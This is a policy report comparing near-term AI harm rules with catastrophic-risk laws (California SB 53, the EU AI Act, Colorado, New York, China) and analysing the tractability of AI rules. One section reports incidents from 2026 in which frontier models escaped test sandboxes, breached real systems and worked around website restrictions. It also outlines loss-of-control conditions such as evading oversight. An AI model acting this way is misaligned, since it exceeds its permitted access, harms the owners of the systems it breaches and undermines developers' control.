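# Near-Term AI Regulation and Catastrophic Risk: Tractability, Sequencing and US Executive Action

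## What separates near-term AI harms from catastrophic risk

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have two agendas. One deals with near-term harms, which AI systems already in use cause, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, harm to children, and deepfakes (AI-generated images or recordings of things that people never said or did). The other deals with catastrophic risk, the chance of very large, hard-to-reverse harm from advanced AI through accident or misuse. A legislature can pass only so many bills in a session, and a president's agencies employ only so many people who understand the technology, so governments have to decide which problems to address first and how much attention to give each.

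California enacted laws on both near-term AI harms and catastrophic risk in the autumn of 2025. On September 29, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers the most powerful AI models (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Two weeks later, Newsom signed SB 243, which covers chatbots that form relationships with their users. It requires operators to tell users that the software is not human and to publish a protocol for keeping suicidal content away from them (Bloomberg Government, *Newsom Signs Bill Imposing Rules on Chatbots*, 2025). If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also give further notices and limit sexually explicit material.

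Sequencing means choosing the order of rules so that earlier ones affect how likely later ones are to pass, or how good they are. A legislature that does this passes the first rule partly for the sake of the second, so signing two bills two weeks apart is not enough to count as sequencing.

California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives an unusually exact definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault,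 extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 applies to frontier models. The term usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so older models stop qualifying as better ones arrive. Companies need a definition they can check in advance, so the law covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. More computing power does not always make a model more capable, and the law requires California's Department of Technology to reassess the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

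A catastrophic accident is a catastrophe in which an advanced system acts in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. If a terrorist gets help with a pathogen from a model, that is misuse. The distinction matters for regulation because screening users may prevent misuse but does nothing about a system that goes wrong when well-meaning people use it.

### Four scales in place of one

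Writers on AI policy often call the two agendas "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected other researchers' definitions of those words and found that they ran several ideas together. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as the ones society faces today, and long-term issues by technology, as the ones that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone pulled the labels apart into four scales:

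- capability: how advanced the AI system behind the problem is
- impact: how far off the effects on society are
- certainty: how well people understand the problem, as against speculating about it
- extremity: how large the harm could be

Each scale is continuous. Capability and impact both concern time, but an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on the other. An unfair algorithm in use today, for example, could entrench inequality for decades. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why people choose the problems they work on. Someone who wants to prevent the worst outcomes usually has to accept more speculation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension is perhaps a central reason the field split into two camps.

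Confusing how soon a harm might occur with how extreme it would be has led to arguments that don't address the opposing claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey data showing that experts did not expect such AI soon, but Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Open disputes like this are less common than disengagement, though. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, and classed 95.4 percent of them as disengaged from the other field. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side. Some of the disengagement must be ordinary specialisation.

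Five cases, placed on all four scales, show how much a single timeline hides.

| Case | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Ordinary systems in wide use | Now | Mechanism well understood, particular claims in dispute | Modest for each person, possibly millions of people |
| Chatbot that harms a teenager | Current chatbots | Now | Clear enough for legislators to act, frequency poorly known | Up to death, one user at a time |
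| Model that finds and exploits software flaws | Frontier models | Now | Ability demonstrated, net effect on security unclear | From one company's data to a power grid |
| AI-assisted pathogen | Frontier models | Unknown, possibly soon | Developers cannot rule it out | Possibly a pandemic |
| Loss of control over a highly capable system | Beyond the systems of late 2025 | Unknown | Experts disagree on whether it is plausible | Up to human extinction |

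Hiring discrimination is a familiar type of harm and is counted among AI's "present harms", but the facts of the largest case are still unresolved. More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination action against Workday, whose software helps employers screen applications. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, reported a plaintiff's allegation that the software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. Workday disputes the claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company asked the court to break up the age group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored these applicants, and warned that the other proposed classes could include millions of people.

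Harms from chatbots are hard to count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the users of AI companion apps in the tens of millions and finds that a small share show increased loneliness and less social contact. If chatbots contributed to the deaths of 60 teenagers over a year, in 60 separate conversations, the toll would exceed the figure of 50 in SB 53 but would not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident.

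The evidence for AI's hacking capability is strong. An AI agent in one competition identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The evidence that AI could help create pathogens is weaker. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Those tests don't show that the models would help, or how far the need for materials and laboratory skill would still stop an attacker.

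Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, a tendency to use them in harmful ways, and a setting that gives it enough access to do damage. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

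### One event or many

All five cases suggest that a catastrophe is an event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view. The paper concerns existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. That is a far higher bar than California's threshold of 50 casualties.

On the decisive view, catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically when a system far more intelligent than humans pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. On the accumulative view, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions, each confined at first to one part of society, such as finance or the news media. These disruptions worsen one another and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.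 Kasirzadeh compares this process to the buildup of greenhouse gases from many individually minor emissions.

The paper's worked example is set in 2040. By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned insecure household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots follow. Old disinformation hampers every attempt to restore order, countries absorbed in their own crises cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

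This is a thought experiment with no probabilities attached, and its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would itself be a catastrophe. The story therefore does more to explain why a weakened society might fail to recover than to show that small harms alone can bring one down. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That makes a global crisis more plausible, but it gives less support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, since the damage from the pandemic was not.

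The distinction blurs the line between the near-term and catastrophic-risk agendas. A deepfake is a near-term harm to the person it depicts and, on the accumulative view, also a very small contribution to a catastrophe. SB 53 excludes that contribution because it requires a single incident. On the accumulative view, the chatbot law that Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53 also modestly addresses catastrophic risk.

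### Why dates no longer sort the cases

In 2020, near-term AI harms could still be separated from catastrophic risks fairly well by date, because the systems that worried people most did not yet exist. By 2026 this no longer worked. In July of that year, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had then found three incidents of its own among 141,006 test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment online. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which its model Claude worked around restrictions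 on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact.

These incidents did little damage and fell well short of loss of control in the strict sense. Anthropic judged the hacking misaligned but narrow, since the models never strayed from their assigned exercises or tried to hide what they had done. Yet an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from a developer's limits are two of the three forms of incident that SB 53 lists. Weak versions of the conditions for loss of control were also present, including an open internet connection that nobody had meant to provide. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, its Mythos 5 model still took offensive actions. A rule against this kind of behaviour would address catastrophic risk, even though the behaviour is as current as the conduct at issue in the Workday case.

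Institutions draw the boundary in different places. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which removed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts but kept scams, fake intimate images and companion apps. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines where research on race falls in the AI literature, uses the definition dominant in frontier developers' own safety frameworks. Under that definition, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. *Whose Safety?* acknowledges that its finding that research on race is classed as ethics results partly from this definition.

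The rest of this report classifies AI harms by kind, regardless of when they occur. Near-term harms are those that AI systems already in use cause, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes, privacy loss and harm to children. Catastrophic risk covers very large, hard-to-reverse harm from advanced AI, and includes present incidents when the same capability or behaviour could cause such harm on a larger scale. Hacking by frontier models therefore counts as a catastrophic risk, along with pathogens and loss of control, while biased hiring and chatbots that harm teenagers count as near-term harms. Discrimination is near-term by definition, so this classification is not evidence that it matters less. Harms that might accumulate into a catastrophe also count as near-term. Part of the case for near-term rules depends on whether these harms raise catastrophic risk, which is a factual question that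 a definition should not settle in advance.

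## How existing AI laws divide between the two

Most AI laws deal with near-term harms. The law firm Fisher Phillips says US state AI laws usually cover bias, discrimination and consumer deception, and describes a law on catastrophic harm as unusual. But laws do not always take effect in the order in which legislatures pass them. Two of the most ambitious near-term laws, the European Union's rules for high-risk AI and Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, ran into long delays, and rules for the most powerful models took effect before either of them.

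### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a law about uses of AI. The proposal banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required openness about some others. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, reports that legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. That chapter's rules for the most capable models began to apply before most of the Act.

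The Act became law in the summer of 2024 and applies in stages. The EU changed several of the dates in 2026, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. These are the dates now in force:

- **February 2, 2025:** bans on certain uses, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work and in schools
- **August 2, 2025:** duties on general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk"
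- **August 2, 2026:** most remaining rules, including a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models
- **December 2, 2026:** new bans that the Omnibus added, and a deadline for older systems to mark the content they generate as artificial
- **December 2, 2027:** duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and education (originally August 2026)
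- **August 2, 2028:** duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027)

The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. These duties have little to do with catastrophe, but the Act adds stricter ones that do, for models with systemic risk. It presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's systemic-risk duties and none of California's.

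Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk in SB 53. It includes large-scale harm to public health, security or fundamental rights, and the harm need not come from a single incident. In practice, the EU has concentrated on extreme risks. The 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide, singles out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

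The high-risk rules contain most of the Act's protection against discrimination, and they were the ones delayed, partly because the technical standards for them were not ready. Companies can show that they comply by following a harmonised standard, a detailed specification that the EU recognises for this purpose. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

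The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to the Code of Practice instead, though following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would. The frontier rules started on time without finished standards because the EU accepted this weaker substitute. That was easier to do for a handful of large developers than for every employer, bank and school that uses AI.

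The Council of the EU gave the postponement final approval on June 29, 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives July 27 as the date the amendment took effect, only six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gained time. If so, the dispute over whether the demands on high-risk systems are excessive will return before December 2027.

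The EU retreated on some near-term harms but acted on others. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists two new bans that started on December 2, 2026, one on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that companies may now process more sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The EU wrote and applied these bans on well-understood practices within months, while its general duties for high-risk systems waited for standards.

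### Colorado

Colorado tried the same kind of broad near-term law on a smaller scale. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and users also had to assess each system's impact. The act was billed as the country's first comprehensive AI law, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

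Nobody ever had to comply with the original law. Its start date moved from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 while a lawsuit went ahead. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, with final passage on May 12 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it two days later.

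DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the new act removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin notes that it also drops the impact assessments. The remaining provisions give rights to the people being decided about. Companies must give notice when software materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, though the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) grants this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

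Under the new act, an older applicant whom hiring software has ranked near the bottom can find out that software was involved and ask a person to look again. The employer has no new duty to check whether the software ranks older people lower in general. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the applicant would have to discover the pattern and prove it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, under a consumer protection law with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before enforcing the act. The act's requirements are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay them. The detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. In *Comments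 on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

Goodwin attributes the retreat to growing worries about overregulation, and sees signs of those worries in the EU's agreement to delay its own high-risk rules and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The European and Colorado delays are therefore not fully independent evidence about near-term rules. They also don't show that legislators had lost interest in near-term harms, since Colorado passed a chatbot safety act, HB 26-1263, in the same session.

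### California and New York

California's first attempt to regulate catastrophic risk, SB 1047, failed when Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and would have required them to be able to shut such a model down. The technology industry ran major lobbying campaigns against it, according to the policy tracking firm MultiState. In the month before the veto, Newsom had signed 17 narrower bills on generative AI, including measures on sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes and the marking of AI-generated content.

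The link between the near-term rules of 2024 and the catastrophic-risk law of 2025 is weak, although the order looks like sequencing. SB 53 descends from SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Between the two bills, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, whose 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. The narrower laws may have made it politically easier for Newsom to return to catastrophic risk, but nothing in SB 53 depends on them. SB 53 even kept a threshold based on the computing power used in training, although Newsom's veto message had criticised SB 1047 for focusing only on the largest and most expensive models.

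New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change in less than a year. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill put broad duties on developers without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

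The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removed the prohibition and replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the maximum penalties fell to a tenth of their earlier level.

| Bill | Who is covered | Central duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
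|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Release no model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, keep the ability to shut models down, hire outside auditors | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, 30% for repeats | Vetoed September 2024 |
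| RAISE Act as first passed (New York) | Large developers of frontier models | Deploy no model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, report incidents | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced before taking effect |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
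| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Due January 1, 2027 |

The published framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it uses outside assessors. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a developer can face a penalty for breaking a cautious framework but may face none for following a lax one. According to a comparison by the law firm Davis Polk, New York's additions include an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee the act and that large developers must help fund. Before they develop or deploy a frontier model, these developers must also file a statement with the department identifying their owners, and renew it every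 two years. New York left out California's whistleblower protections.

Both states define reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic concluded that its models had not tried to hide what they did in the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026, and nobody was hurt. Under these definitions, the company probably would not have had to report the break-ins, even though SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among its catastrophic scenarios.

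The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest firm that California counts as large. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Still, SB 53 took effect on schedule, as the law firm Alston & Bird confirms, and large developers have had to comply since January 2026. Colorado passed its discrimination act 16 months before California signed SB 53, but the Colorado act's duties have yet to start. Many of California's near-term laws also took effect on time, although in 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the 2024 laws on election deepfakes.

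### China

China regulated AI one application at a time, starting with recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in apps and online shops. Most people would not have called this technology dangerous. The rules, which took effect in March 2022, let users switch off personalised recommendations, restricted price discrimination, and required services that could sway public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the government.

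Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar generated media, followed in January 2023. They required labels on content that might mislead people, and consent from anyone whose face or voice a user edited. In August 2023 China added interim measures for generative AI services such as chatbots. Providers had to use lawfully obtained training data and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". More detailed labelling rules took effect in September 2025.

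The later rules required providers of deepfake tools and chatbots that could sway public opinion to file their algorithms through the system that the government had set up under the first rules, for recommendation algorithms. Officials therefore had a working registry before generative AI became widespread. This is a clearer case of an early rule helping a later one than anything in California. However, the registry mainly served to control information, and a filing system built for that purpose does not equip a government to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

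China first addressed catastrophic risk in guidance that did not bind companies. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published by a national standards committee in 2024, named weapons misuse and future loss of control among its risks. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). This was a statement of intent, and China has yet to write the texts that will determine how far the standards deal with catastrophic risk.

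### Counting laws by type of risk

Researchers have tried counting AI laws, since a handful of well-known ones could give a misleading picture. The main database is AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents from AGORA that last had major activity between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. It uses ratings of each document against the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy.

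A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored a document 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk in a few sentences at most, and 3 if it described specific measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more. The taxonomy does not divide risks into near-term and catastrophic, so the second column sorts some of them by the definitions above.

| Risk | Agenda | Documents mentioning it | Documents with detailed measures |
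|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Near-term | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Near-term | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Unfair discrimination | Near-term | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Exposure to toxic content | Near-term | 38 (6%) | 17 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Catastrophic | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Catastrophic | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | Catastrophic | 38 (6%) | 10 |

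Federal documents address both catastrophic risk and discrimination, and more of them contain detailed measures on cyberattacks and weapons than on unfair treatment. Catastrophic accidents get little coverage, with only 10 of the 684 documents describing specific measures against AI systems that pursue their own goals. The numbers probably overstate attention to catastrophic misuse, because the cyberattacks and weapons category also includes ordinary malware and autonomous weapons, and 415 of the documents mention national security. The rows can't be added into a total for each agenda, since one document can appear in several of them.

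Nearly half the documents (332) mention security weaknesses in AI systems, the most common risk, and another 261 mention unreliable performance. These risks don't fit neatly into either agenda, because each could mean a hospital tool that misreads scans or a frontier model that someone steals.

State legislatures lean much more towards near-term harms. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) found that 13 states had enacted or substantially updated AI laws since its previous newsletter, on subjects including companion chatbots, deepfakes and health insurance. Hung and colleagues did not cover state laws.

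The ratings are rough. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, which compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the wider project of about 1,000 documents, warns that the software tended to count a risk as covered wherever a document used governance language. "Governance failure" appears among the most covered risks, but the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* concludes that the software processed the term too poorly for that result to be usable.

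Even perfect ratings would be a poor measure of the law's strength, because a bill that died in committee counts the same as an enacted statute. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. It gets no more weight than a section in AGORA, which took 664 days to become law, that names AI as a possible topic for research fellowships in hydrology.

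Counts of AI documents also leave out most general laws. The age discrimination case against Workday rests on a 1967 federal statute that does not mention AI, so such a count misses the protection this statute gives job applicants. The omission matters more for near-term harms than for catastrophic ones, because fraud, discrimination and invasion of privacy were illegal long before anyone used AI to commit them, while few older laws deal with a system that escapes its developer's control. A low count for discrimination may therefore mean that the law already covers much of it.

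A count of laws also doesn't measure whether anyone enforces them. Colorado's 2024 act would be included as an enacted statute with detailed measures against discrimination, even though it never protected anyone.

### The order in each place

Near-term rules usually passed first, but that is weak evidence that legislators planned the order. The EU put near-term and catastrophic-risk rules in one statute. California based its frontier law on an earlier frontier bill, and New York copied California. Only Chinese officials clearly built later rules on an earlier one, and China has not yet adopted binding rules on catastrophic risk.

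| Place | Order of adoption | Order in which duties began or are due |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Both agendas in one act (2024), high-risk rules postponed and new bans added (2026) | Near-term bans (February 2025), general-purpose and systemic-risk models (August 2025), bans on AI-made sexual images (December 2026), high-risk uses (December 2027 and August 2028) |
| Colorado | Discrimination act (2024), narrower act on automated decisions and a chatbot act (2026) | 2024 act never applied, automated decisions due January 2027 |
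| California | Narrow near-term laws signed and SB 1047 vetoed (2024), SB 53 and the chatbot law SB 243 (2025) | Several near-term laws (from January 2025), SB 53 and SB 243 (January 2026) |
| New York | Companion chatbot law (2025), RAISE Act (signed December 2025, amended March 2026) | Chatbot duties (November 2025), RAISE duties due January 2027 |
| China | Recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, content labels | March 2022, January 2023, August 2023 and September 2025, with life-cycle safety standards announced in November 2026 |

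## What makes an AI rule tractable

Legislators may have passed near-term rules first because those rules were easier to pass. People who argue for starting with near-term rules usually make a stronger claim, that these rules are more tractable. Tractability is the share of a problem that one more unit of effort is likely to solve. The term comes from a framework that philanthropists use to choose between causes by weighing their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 for the group that became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*.

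In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave each factor an exact definition. These definitions underlie 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers charity:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

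Multiplying the three together cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done ÷ extra person or dollar, the figure that someone with a limited budget wants.

Suppose ten people work on a problem and solving all of it would save 1,000 lives. Solving each percent of the problem saves 10 lives. If a 1 percent increase in staff solves 0.1 percent of the problem, tractability is 0.1. Hiring one more person increases the staff by 10 percent, so that person can expect to save 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 10 lives.

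An easy rule can still be a poor use of effort if it prevents little harm or would have passed anyway. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people, by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). The ban may do a lot of good, but one more lobbyist supporting it would probably have made no difference. The reverse mistake is to pick a problem only because it is huge and neglected. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and gets little direct research, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about.

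Differences in size can also outweigh differences in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that one cause can easily be 300 times larger than another, but that claiming one is 100 times more tractable requires a special explanation. For example, nobody may have a feasible plan for the harder problem, or returns may be far from logarithmic, meaning that successive doublings of effort solve very different amounts of the problem.

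Returns to lawmaking are often far from logarithmic, since a campaign that wins 49 percent of the votes gets no law. The framework can account for this by using probabilities. 80,000 Hours scores a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10 percent reduction in the problem.

### Four parts and a worked example

A rule's tractability has four parts. The first two are the probability that the rule passes and the probability that it then survives court challenges and attempts at repeal. The third is technical feasibility, or whether anyone knows how to do what the rule demands. The fourth is enforceability, or whether the government can detect violations and make companies comply. Feasibility and enforceability together determine how much of the harm the rule averts while in force, so the example below combines them in one number.

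In a hypothetical example, a government has enough staff to push for only one of two rules, and neither would pass without that push. One rule requires labels on AI-generated content, to reduce deception. The other requires developers to test frontier models before release, to reduce catastrophic risk.

| | Labelling | Pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of enactment | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Chance of survival, once enacted | 0.7 | 0.5 |
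| Share of target harm averted while in force | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.084 | 0.0075 |

On average, the push for labelling averts 8.4 percent of the harm from deceptive content, and the push for testing averts 0.75 percent of the harm from catastrophes. The first figure is 11.2 times the second, so labelling is the better choice unless the expected harm from catastrophes (its size multiplied by its probability) is more than about 11 times the expected harm from deceptive content. If deceptive content does $1 billion of damage, the break-even point is $11.2 billion of expected catastrophic damage, equivalent to a 1 percent chance of a $1.12 trillion catastrophe.

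The result depends heavily on the 0.05 chance that the testing rule passes. With everything else fixed, the break-even ratio is 0.56 divided by that chance.

| Chance of enacting the testing rule | Product | How many times larger its target harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 0.0075 | 11.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.015 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 2.8 |
| 0.56 | 0.084 | 1 |

Nobody can reliably tell whether an undrafted bill has a 1 percent or a 5 percent chance of passing, and that difference alone moves the break-even point from 56 to 11. The calculation is therefore more useful for working out what someone would have to believe to prefer one option than for choosing between them.

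Weakening a bill makes it easier to pass but reduces the harm it averts. California and New York made this trade when they dropped their bans on releasing unreasonably risky models. A testing rule that only required developers to publish their results might have a 0.3 chance of passing and avert 0.05 of the harm. With the same chance of survival, the product would also be 0.0075.

### Whether near-term rules are the tractable ones

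How broadly people define the near-term and catastrophic-risk agendas can determine which looks more tractable. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one, so "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health". A ban on sexual deepfakes will look far more tractable than addressing catastrophic risk as a whole, but a duty to report incidents could look more tractable than addressing discrimination as a whole.

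Rules on election deepfakes are easy to pass. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states that had enacted them by July 2026. These rules have done less well in court, because American judges apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech based on its content. Under this test, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

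California's AB 2839 failed that test in August 2025. The law banned realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and allowed anyone who received one to sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest. But the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and not those that flattered one. Defamation and privacy law already gave victims a remedy, and the state could have written a narrower law, such as a ban on false information about when and where to vote.

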